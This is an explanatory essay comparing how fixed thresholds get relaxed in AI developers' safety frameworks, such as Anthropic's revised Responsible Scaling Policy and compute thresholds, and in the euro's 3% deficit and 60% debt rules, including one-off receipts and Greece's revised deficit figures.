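# How Fixed Numerical Thresholds Are Relaxed When They Cannot Be Met, in AI Safety Frameworks and Fiscal Rules

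## What a numerical threshold does and how one gets relaxed

A numerical threshold is a number fixed in advance, with a stated consequence for reaching it or missing it. Governments write such numbers into budget rules and treaties. Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) developers have written thresholds, mostly non-numerical, into the policies that govern when they may train or release a model. When a threshold proves hard to meet, the people bound by it often change it or reinterpret it.

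Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publicly committed in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This implied a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise. The new version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits it to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

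The fiscal case is older. The treaty behind the euro limited a member country's public debt to 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), with an exception for debt that was falling fast enough. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reported in its *Opinion of the Central Bank Council concerning convergence in the European Union* (1998) that Belgium's debt was 122.2% of GDP in 1997 and Italy's was 121.6%. In May 1998 the European Council (1998), the meeting of heads of state or government, admitted Belgium, Italy and nine other countries to the euro.

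### Why people fix a number in advance

Whoever sets a threshold usually expects to face pressure to relax it later. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. A government doesn't want houses built there, so it declares that it will not pay for flood defences. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a dam costs 50 million and the houses, once built, are worth 200 million. Once the houses are there, the dam is worth building, so the government would build it. People foresee this and build their houses, and the government ends up paying for the dam. A rule that the government could not lift would have prevented both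 the houses and the expense.

Countries joining the euro were in a similar position, with a strong reason to cut their deficits before the decision on entry and a weaker one afterwards. The Bundesbank warned that meeting the requirements only at the moment of entry would not be enough. More than five years earlier, in December 1992, both houses of the German parliament had tried to constrain whoever would make the decision by resolving that the criteria must be read "narrowly and strictly" and that "opportunist considerations" must play no part.

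An AI developer can easily promise to hold back a dangerous model while no such model exists, but keeping the promise is much harder once the model is ready and rivals are about to release theirs. Anthropic had this in mind when it wrote its original policy. In announcing the new one, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had meant the original as a "forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for a launch. It reported that this part had worked, because it had built better filters for dangerous content to comply with its own rules on chemical and biological weapons. The filters do exist, but this assessment is the company's own.

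How tightly a threshold binds depends on who can change it. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected some people to be upset at the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic's board can approve a new version. The euro's limits were set in a treaty that every member country had ratified, so they were much harder to rewrite, though not harder to reinterpret.

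Changing a threshold because of new information is not time inconsistency. In the flood-plain example, the government learns nothing new between the promise and the dam. A developer that set a threshold in 2023 has learned a good deal since, and may find that the old threshold measures the wrong thing. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a holder has learned something or given in to pressure, because holders will claim to have learned something in both cases. Telling the two apart requires evidence from before the pressure began, and a threshold fixed in advance provides some.

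A numerical threshold also lets people who were not part of the negotiations check whether it has been met, so everyone can see when it is missed. The Bundesbank printed a table of fifteen countries against four reference values, and anyone who reads down the debt column can see, without any expertise, that only four countries were under 60%. The Bundesbank also observed that for many people the credibility of the monetary union was linked to observance of the criteria.

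A numerical threshold also holds rivals to the same standard. Each country seeking entry faced the same 60% limit, so none could complain that another had an easier test. Anthropic hoped for something similar when it published its first policy in 2023, a "race to the top" in which competitors would copy and improve on one another's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, but the companies' thresholds differ more than their frameworks do. In its threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares it with other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that changes every year. Two models with the same abilities could therefore be above one company's threshold and below the other's.

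### The kinds of threshold in AI

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply and the decisions it will take. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twenty companies have since committed to publishing one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had. Most such arrangements remain voluntary, though the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

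Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment: if a model reaches capability X, the developer will put safeguard Y in place or delay the work until it does. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes two kinds of threshold that apply one after the other. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, combining probability and severity, above which the developer does not accept the activity.

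Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company tests whether a model could give a novice "meaningful" help in making a known biological weapon. If it could, the model has crossed the capability threshold that OpenAI calls High. OpenAI then adds safeguards and may release the model only if it judges that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both steps depend on how OpenAI interprets "meaningful" and "sufficiently."

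A developer setting a risk threshold also has to choose what to compare its model with. It can measure risk against a fixed year, such as 2023, or count only marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. A fixed baseline is stable but may put a careful developer at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum warned that with a marginal baseline, each company may add a little risk and stay under its own threshold while the total rises, which it called "risk creep".

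Compute thresholds are simpler. They apply a rule to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both use a compute threshold to identify the models that carry heavier duties. A developer can calculate how much computation a model will use before training starts, but that amount is only an indirect measure of the model's danger.

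AI developers define most of their capability thresholds in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's current threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research concerns progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds for the "important flexibility" they offer while methods of risk assessment are young. Another reason for using words is that AI developers have no equivalent of the component failure records that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident. The Frontier Model Forum found that when AI developers do give figures, these often come from consulting experts.

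A few capability thresholds do contain numbers:

- Magic, a maker of coding models, counts a model as dangerous if, among other things, it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold.
- OpenAI's highest level for self-improving AI includes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024.
- Anthropic's February 2026 policy has a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

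Developers can also put numbers on a model's behaviour. xAI accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the public test MASK. That threshold is precise but lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass.

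Elsewhere, the numbers are in the provisions surrounding the capability thresholds. Some determine when to test. From October 2024, Anthropic tied its full assessments to a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Others define how much harm is catastrophic. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, whereas the catastrophic level in the United Kingdom's National Risk Register starts at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. Still others are dates and intervals, such as the three to six months between the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes.

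RAND, a US research institute, ranks security for a model's weights (the learned values that make up the model, which a thief could copy) from SL1 to SL5, by the attacker it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for an easy target, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of leading state-level hacking organisations, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of them. The numbers only put the levels in order, and each level is defined by a verbal description of an attacker.

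### What "unattainable" can mean

People who relax a threshold often say that nobody could have met it. The claim can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

A threshold may be technically impossible to meet, meaning that no one knows how to meet it at any price. The nearest example in AI is SL5, which RAND described as "currently not possible". RAND also said, in a remark Anthropic cited, that SL5 would probably need help from the national security community, so a company may be able to reach it later by working with a state.

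It may be possible to meet a threshold, but not by the deadline. Belgium would have had to cut its debt by 62 percentage points to reach 60% of GDP. At three points a year, that would take more than twenty years, and the decision on the euro was due in months. The question was only whether Belgium could cut its debt fast enough, not whether it could ever reach 60%, and a record of past reductions can largely answer it.

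A threshold may also be possible to meet, but only through a step that the holder refuses to take. Any developer can stop training a model. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. That may be a good reason not to pause, but it does not show that pausing is impossible. Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so its argument rested on a forecast. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, said that on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

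The three meanings are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic described the safeguards for its higher levels both as "very hard to meet unilaterally" and as possibly "outright impossible" without collective action. A holder that is unwilling to accept the burden of meeting a threshold has an obvious motive to call it impossible, because nobody can blame it for failing to do the impossible. A reader can ask whether anyone else has met the threshold, how fast the holder was moving towards it, and who would have borne the burden of going faster.

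### The forms of relaxation

A relaxation is any change after which conduct that would have breached the old threshold no longer counts as a breach. This definition applies whatever the holder's motives, and a relaxation may be justified. Most relaxations take one of the following forms. The Anthropic examples come from the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in July 2026, except where another source is named.

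- Lower the number, or raise it where it is a ceiling. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled one of its limits between full assessments, from three months of accumulated improvements to six.
- Move the date. The level stays and the holder gets longer to reach it, as when a legislature postpones the start of a duty.
- Change the measure. In July 2026 Anthropic settled that its threshold for automated research would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.
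- Reread the wording. The euro treaty excused a debt ratio that was "sufficiently diminishing", and in 1998 governments read those words as covering debts of more than 120% of GDP.
- Narrow the scope. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop; until then it had excluded only those working for a state.
- Suspend the threshold under stated conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection, according to the Frontier Model Forum, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.
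- Turn a duty into an aim. The plans for safeguards that Anthropic has published since February 2026 are, in the words of the policy, "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

A single revision can loosen a framework in one place and tighten it in another. In October 2024 Anthropic also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The same revision added a new threshold for models that speed up AI research. Anyone comparing two versions has to apply the test to each clause, because someone who judges only the whole document can miss that one part was loosened while another was tightened.

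Some forms are also harder for outsiders to detect than others. Outsiders can find a changed number by comparing the old and new texts, but a changed interpretation leaves the text as it was. A threshold that the holder never defined is harder still to check. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, intending to specify them later, and wrote in 2026 that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It decided against this because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. If it had done so, outsiders would have had no earlier definition to compare with the new one.

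## Choosing the number

People who set a threshold can choose the number in three ways. They can decide how much harm they will accept and calculate the number from that, base it on what the people bound by the threshold can achieve, or pick a round figure that seems about right. Many thresholds mix these methods, and the people who set them don't always record which they used.

If a threshold is derived from how much harm is acceptable, anyone who wants to relax it has to argue either that the harm is smaller than people thought or that more harm is acceptable. Outsiders can judge both arguments. But the calculation needs a probability and a size for each kind of harm, and without good estimates, whoever does it can get almost any answer by adjusting the inputs.

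People will probably meet a number based on what is achievable, at least at first. Karnofsky favours this approach for AI developers, in the form of commitments that are "ambitious but achievable". But such a number mostly reflects present conditions, so it may permit a good deal of harm if everyone is doing badly when it is set, and it goes out of date when conditions change.

Negotiators can agree on a round figure without agreeing on a theory behind it, and the public can remember it. The figure is hard to defend later, when someone asks why the limit is 3 and not 4.

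### Where the 3% deficit limit came from

The euro's limit on government deficits, 3% of GDP, began in the French finance ministry in June 1981. Guy Abeille, an economist who worked there, told the story in a 2010 newspaper article and a 2012 interview. Mitchell quotes both at length in *Options for Europe* as part of an argument against the euro's fiscal rules.

François Mitterrand, who had just become president, wanted a simple rule that appeared to have economists' backing and that he could use to turn down ministers who asked for more money. Until then officials had thought about the deficit in francs. The previous government had treated 30 billion francs as its political limit, and the ministry used financial "gymnastics" to stay below it. The deficit then rose to about 55 billion in 1981 and was forecast to exceed 100 billion in 1982. One evening Pierre Bilger, the deputy director of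 the budget department, called in Abeille and some other economists to find a rule.

They decided to express the deficit as a share of GDP, which turned an alarming sum into a small percentage. Their projections gave a ratio of around 3%. Abeille recalled that 1% or 2% would have been too restrictive, and that 3% had "no other foundation than the circumstances of the day". He said the work took less than an hour and nobody expected the rule to last beyond 1981.

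The French limit was therefore chosen partly because it was achievable and partly because it was convenient. Nobody in the room calculated what size of deficit would do harm. Abeille was recalling events from almost thirty years before. The parliamentary record confirms that the government was using the limit, but not how officials picked it. In the 1982–83 session Christian Pierret, who reported on the budget for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, told members that the President's strict commitments limited the deficit to 3% of GDP.

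According to Mitchell, France took the 3% rule to the conference on monetary union that opened in December 1990. Its own deficit that year was 2.5% of GDP, so it could propose the limit comfortably. Belgium's deficit was 6.8% and Italy's was 11.4%.

### How 60% entered the treaty

The debt limit has a different origin. Buti and Gaspar (2021), in *Maastricht values*, recall that the negotiators agreed on this limit, 60% of GDP, before the 3% deficit limit. Over the five years to 1989, the simple average debt of the twelve negotiating countries was almost exactly 60%.

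Belgium, Ireland and Italy had debts near or above 100% of GDP, well above the average, so the negotiators added the exception for debts that were falling fast enough. They put both numbers in a protocol annexed to the treaty and called them "reference values".

Buti and Gaspar write that the two values have no solid basis in theory or evidence, and that nobody claimed otherwise at the time. *Why 3 and 60 per cent?* (Priewe, 2020) concludes that both entered the treaty by coincidence and finds later attempts to justify them unconvincing. A policy brief from the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2012), a German foundation, says instead that 3% was calculated from 60% and the growth rate of the time. France had been using 3% since 1981, so the number can't have first come from that calculation, but the calculation may have made it easier for the other governments to accept.

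### The arithmetic connecting 3% and 60%

The calculation concerns where a country's debt ends up if it runs the same deficit every year. Let *b* be debt as a share of GDP, *d* the deficit as a share of GDP, and *g* the growth of nominal GDP, meaning real growth plus inflation. Each year the economy grows, so last year's debt becomes a smaller share of GDP, and the government adds a new deficit on top:

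new *b* = old *b* / (1 + *g*) + *d*

The ratio stops moving when the new *b* equals the old one. Solving for *b* gives:

*b* = *d*(1 + *g*) / *g*

When growth is only a few per cent, 1 + *g* is close to 1, so the result is roughly *d*/*g*. With a deficit of 3% and growth of 5%, the approximation gives 60% and the exact formula gives 63%. Buti and Gaspar explain that 5% was a reasonable assumption when the treaty was negotiated, because people expected real growth of 3% or more and inflation just under 2%.

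The two limits depend on that assumption, as the table shows.

| Nominal growth | Where debt settles with a 3% deficit | Rough version (*d*/*g*) | Deficit that holds debt at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 60% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 103% | 100% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 153% | 150% | 1.2% |

According to Buti and Gaspar, by 2021 growth in the original twelve countries had been around 3% and their debt was about 100% of GDP. At that rate of growth, a government can keep its deficit at 3% forever and never bring its debt near 60%. The deficit and debt limits had become inconsistent because growth fell, although nobody had relaxed either one.

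Lower growth also slows the fall in debt relative to GDP. Take a country that starts with debt of 120% of GDP and runs a 3% deficit every year. After ten years, its debt would be about 98% of GDP with 5% growth, but still about 116% with 3% growth. The slower-growing country could follow the deficit rule exactly and still look as if it were making no effort to reduce its debt.

Anyone who sets a number based on an assumption should therefore publish the assumption and say how the number changes if it fails. If the treaty had tied the deficit limit to the growth rate, governments would have had to tighten it to about 1.7% when growth fell to 3%. They might have refused, but the choice would have been visible. In *Why 60 and 3 percent?*, Priewe (2020) instead argues that the new relation between interest rates and growth justifies more room for public investment and more time for high-debt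 countries to carry their old debts.

The 3% limit affected what governments did, even without a theory behind it. Buti and Gaspar cite research at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) which found that 3% acted as a "magnet", making both large deficits and large surpluses rarer. Governments treated the ceiling as a normal level and didn't leave enough room in good years to spend more in bad ones. Anyone setting a ceiling should expect something similar and set it below the level they would be content to see every year.

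Basing a debt limit on the harm that debt causes would be difficult even now. La Grande Conversation (2026), a French policy publication, observed that France's debt had passed one supposedly uncrossable level after another, reaching 118% of GDP in December 2025. It concluded that nobody knows at what level France should stabilise its debt, but that a higher level leaves the country more exposed to a sudden shock.

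### Compute thresholds in the EU and the US

Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most capable AI models had a similar problem. They could not measure danger directly, so they chose a quantity they could count, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the fixed number is a proxy for a comparison with other models.

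President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much. Developers had to tell the US government about the training, security and safety tests of any model above it. The threshold was a proxy for models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, and it was meant to last only until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ to define the models it covers.

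Both main figures are powers of ten, and neither law derives its figure from an amount of harm. Their advantages are that they are easy to apply before training and leave a developer little room to argue about them afterwards.

Better algorithms make this kind of threshold less effective because they let developers get the same abilities from less computation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Anthropic in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. The later model would be just as capable but well below the EU's threshold.

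Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it do more computation during use, which a training threshold doesn't count. Anterola and colleagues report that models got up to 59% further in one simulated cyberattack when testers raised the models' budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

Meanwhile, developers keep using more compute for training, so more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. A compute threshold can therefore become both too loose for efficient models and too strict for ordinary ones. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the efficient ones.

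### How much harm counts

Some companies and legislatures have put figures on the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law uses far lower figures of 50 casualties or a billion dollars, and Anterola and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act uses the same ones. An accident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

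All these figures describe how bad an event would have to be, but none gives the probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, a phrase as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Two developers could agree that thousands of deaths would be severe, but one might accept a 1 in 100 chance of that happening and the other only 1 in a million.

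### Turning developers' wording into numbers

Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use into common numerical minimums, which they call floors. Any company could set a stricter threshold, and an outside auditor could check whether a model had crossed the floor. They looked at cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does. They make this calculation with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds. Then they adjust for how the developer releases the model. Openly published weights count for twice as much exposure as a service open to the public, and purely internal use counts for almost none.

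For a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the calculation gives about $67.9 billion of extra cybercrime damage a year, on top of an existing $500 billion. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the extra damage below $1 billion, a benchmark taken from California's SB 53. The comparison is imprecise because SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the other figures are annual totals. The existing damage could also be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues describe most of their other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions.

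Anterola and colleagues set the cyber floor without this calculation. They put it at the first complete success on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had managed this, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues chose "any success at all" over a rate such as 5% because they would have had to defend 5% against every nearby figure. They also require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, to guard against a single lucky run. But with the method they name, one success always lifts that bound above zero, so this requirement adds no protection.

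The harm calculation would have led to a different floor. Under that calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion of damage a year, about fifty times the benchmark. Nearly all of that damage would come from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. So although the paper starts from expected harm, its number comes from an observed change in what models can do.

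Anterola and colleagues decided they could not yet set a floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but there are no past events to check the estimates against.

#### The floor for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. OpenAI sets its threshold at progress five times as fast, sustained for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at two years of progress in one year, and Google DeepMind gives no figure.

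To compare them, Anterola and colleagues ask how much progress each would add beyond the normal rate, *r*. Under Anthropic's wording, progress runs at 2*r* for a year, which adds *r* × 1 year, or one year's worth of normal progress. Under OpenAI's, it runs at 5*r* for *m* months, which adds 4*r* × *m*/12. This is also one year's worth if *m* is 3. They therefore propose as a floor that a model causes AI progress to run at five times the normal rate or more for at least three months.

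They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many public tests, and apply the floor to Mythos Preview as follows.

1. The normal rate comes from two earlier Anthropic models. Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138, and Anthropic released them 357 days apart. That is 16 points in 357 days, or 16.36 points a year.
2. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. The model before it, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older, which is less than three months, so the comparison goes back one more model to Claude Opus 4.5. That model scored 145 and was 134 days older.
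3. The recent rate is 16 points in 134 days, or 43.58 points a year.
4. Dividing 43.58 by 16.36 gives about 2.66. The floor is 5, so Mythos Preview did not cross it.

Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the floor. The scores are approximate, since Anterola and colleagues read them from a chart that Anthropic published, and Anthropic calculates its version of the index from a different selection of tests. The method would also detect an acceleration late, because a model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research.

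The normal rate has to come from a fixed period. If Anterola and colleagues recalculated it every year, steady acceleration would keep raising it, and progress might never appear faster than normal.

A more serious problem is that the two companies' thresholds match only at the exact points used in the derivation. A rate of 2.66 times the trend already exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. If it lasted a full year, it would produce 1.66 years of extra progress, more than either threshold is supposed to represent. That would cross Anthropic's threshold, provided that automated research was a substantial cause, but it would not cross the common floor. Anterola and colleagues intend the floor as a minimum and would let Anthropic keep its stricter threshold. But a company under pressure could cite the floor as a reason to loosen its own threshold.

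### The comparison with nuclear safety

Engineers in other industries have worked with numerical risk limits for decades. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have replaced these limits with vaguer and weaker ones. They focus mainly on the use of AI in defence and critical infrastructure.

They start with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade, Safety Integrity Level 1, allows a failure rate between 1% and 10%, and the highest, Level 4, allows between 0.001% and 0.01%.

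AI frameworks rarely contain anything comparable. Khlaaf and West cite a claim that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", with no probability attached and no definition of catastrophe. Among the few figures developers publish, xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions would fall in the lowest of the four grades, and its limit of 1 in 2 on dishonesty would fall outside them. The comparison is rough because a score on test questions is not the failure rate of a protective system in use.

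Khlaaf and West show that most AI thresholds have no number to compare. They don't show that the number is too high. The difference may not matter much to anyone trying to hold a developer to a limit, since a developer that has named no acceptable probability can't be shown to have exceeded it.

They also object to who makes the decision. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. AI developers currently do both. Khlaaf and West also doubt that anyone can set a meaningful limit for a general-purpose model. They want AI systems assessed for a specific use, just as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. A company that releases a model to the public doesn't know most of its uses in advance, so this would mean regulating the organisations that deploy models as well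 as those that build them.

Developers reply that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities, because risk assessment methods are young and AI has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's failure records. Anthropic has admitted a similar difficulty with a threshold written in words. The company wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, according to Anterola and colleagues.

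The reply is convincing for biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues reached the same conclusion. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because companies, insurers and police forces record large numbers of them, and researchers could use those records to replace many of the assumptions in the harm calculation.

The reply also leaves open who should choose the limit. Starr based his proposed upper limit on the everyday risks that people already accepted, so he did not need a record of reactor accidents. A legislature could similarly decide what yearly chance of an AI incident killing 1,000 people it would tolerate, even before anyone could say whether a particular model met that limit. Developers would then have to compare their estimates, however rough, with the legislature's limit.

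## Measuring whether the number has been reached

Measuring whether a deficit or an AI model has crossed a threshold involves choices, such as which payments count as revenue or which test runs count as successes. These choices can move a result across the threshold without any change to the rule. Euro countries moved their results this way often enough for economists to study the practice statistically. In AI testing, a single scoring choice can change a result more than twentyfold.

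### One-off receipts before the euro

Countries that wanted to join the euro at its start in 1999 had to qualify on their 1997 figures, and France was close to the 3% limit on deficits. The Independent reported that the French government arranged for France Télécom, the state-owned telephone company, to pay it 37.5 billion francs. In return, the state took over the company's pension liabilities before privatising it. The payment was worth 0.5% of GDP, enough to cut a deficit from 3.5% to 3.0%.

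The state received cash at once and took on pensions it would pay for decades, so the deal did not make it half a point richer. But the accounting rules counted the cash as revenue and did not count the pension promises as debt.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had to decide whether the French payment could count, and ruled that it could. According to Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, Eurostat had consulted a committee of national statistical offices and central banks. The committee had the necessary expertise, but its members came from the countries that the limit applied to. When the Belgian telephone company Belgacom made a similar payment in 2003, Eurostat followed the precedent of its lenient decision on France, after difficult debates.

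In December 1996, soon after Eurostat's decision, the heads of government declared in Dublin that public finances must be sustainable and "not affected by measures of temporary effect", according to the Deutsche Bundesbank's *Monthly Report* (1998). The declaration did not change the accounting rules, and governments kept using temporary measures. Italy levied a one-off "euro tax" and promised to refund part of it. The refundable part counted as revenue, although it resembled a loan from taxpayers. In July 1997, French officials put their deficit at 3.5% to 3.7% of GDP and announced temporary taxes and spending cuts to reduce it by 0.4 points, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported. Italy eventually announced a 1997 deficit of 2.7%, well below recent forecasts, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

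In *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, Koen and van den Noord (2004) documented a decade of such measures. When presenting the study, they quoted a retired statistician who recalled that, even when the technical arguments were overwhelming, "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it". Their list understates the total because it omits many small tricks and those that governments never disclosed.

### Borrowing that the deficit leaves out

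One-off receipts are fairly easy to see. Governments can also borrow in ways that add to their debt but not to their deficit. If a government puts money into a state-owned railway and records it as a purchase of shares, the deficit stays the same, because on paper the government has swapped cash for an asset. If the railway uses the money only to cover its regular losses, the government should count the payment as spending, but outsiders have difficulty checking how the money was used.

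von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, looked for signs of this in the fifteen countries that then made up the EU, using data from 1980 to 2003. They compared each year's deficit with the rise in debt:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit

If debt rises by 3.5% of GDP in a year when the government reports a deficit of 2%, the remaining 1.5% is the stock-flow adjustment. These adjustments can have innocent causes, such as a change in exchange rates or a delay between a sale and the payment for it, but most innocent adjustments should cancel out over time and have no particular relation to the deficit. If governments were using stock-flow adjustments to hide deficits, reported deficits should have been lower when adjustments were higher, but only after the EU's deficit rules became binding, which von Hagen and Wolff date to 1998.

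The data fit the second pattern. The correlation between adjustments and deficits was effectively zero (−0.03) from 1980 to 1997, but −0.53 from 1998 to 2003. In a regression that controlled for other influences, each extra point of adjustment after 1998 was associated with a reported deficit about a quarter of a point lower.

von Hagen and Wolff then asked whether the effect came from governments that wanted to exceed 3%. They could not identify these governments by their reported deficits, since those were the figures under suspicion. They used expected growth in debt of more than 3% of GDP as a sign instead. In these cases each point of adjustment went with a deficit about 0.6 points lower, and in the others they found no clear effect. The link was also strongest for the part of the deficit that recessions cause, when cutting spending or raising taxes hurts most.

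Budget surpluses could explain some of this without any trickery. Finland's debt in 2003 was 64 points of GDP higher than its past deficits implied, largely because it had used surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt. But the 0.6-point result comes from data with no surplus years, and the quarter-point result remained when von Hagen and Wolff excluded Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg. Their method shows a pattern across countries, but it cannot show that any particular transaction was a trick.

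The test is based on an economic model in which a government weighs the burden of obeying a rule against the damage to its reputation if someone catches it cheating. In that model, the best limit is likely to be stricter than it would be if every government reported honestly. *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* supports the general idea, finding that gimmicks became more likely as deficit rules became more binding.

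### The Greek audit

Greece joined the euro on the basis of its deficit for 1999, which it first reported as 1.6% of GDP. In spring 2004 a new Greek government began auditing the public accounts. That November, Eurostat (2004) reported on the revised figures.

| Year | Deficit as first reported (% of GDP) | Deficit as revised in 2004 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| 1998 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
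| 1999 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | surplus of 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

On the revised figures, Greece's deficit was above 3% of GDP in all of these years. Two corrections explain most of the change for 1999. Greece had left out military spending worth 0.86% of GDP. It had also left out or misrecorded payments into state-owned companies worth 0.73% of GDP, which Eurostat counted as spending rather than share purchases. The 1999 deficit would have been under the limit without the military correction, at about 2.6%, or without the company payments correction, at about 2.7%.

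Both corrections depended on accounting choices. A government can record spending on a tank when it pays or when the army receives the tank. Eurostat asked for figures based on deliveries, but Greece had none, so the revised figures are based on payments. Eurostat changed its rules on military equipment again in 2006, which seemed to support some of Greece's earlier practice. Greek ministers also argued that the 1999 deficit had been below 3% under the accounting standard in force when Greece applied. Eurostat had already written that the change of standard made little difference, because most of the money going into state companies had come from EU grants and both standards treated that money as spending.

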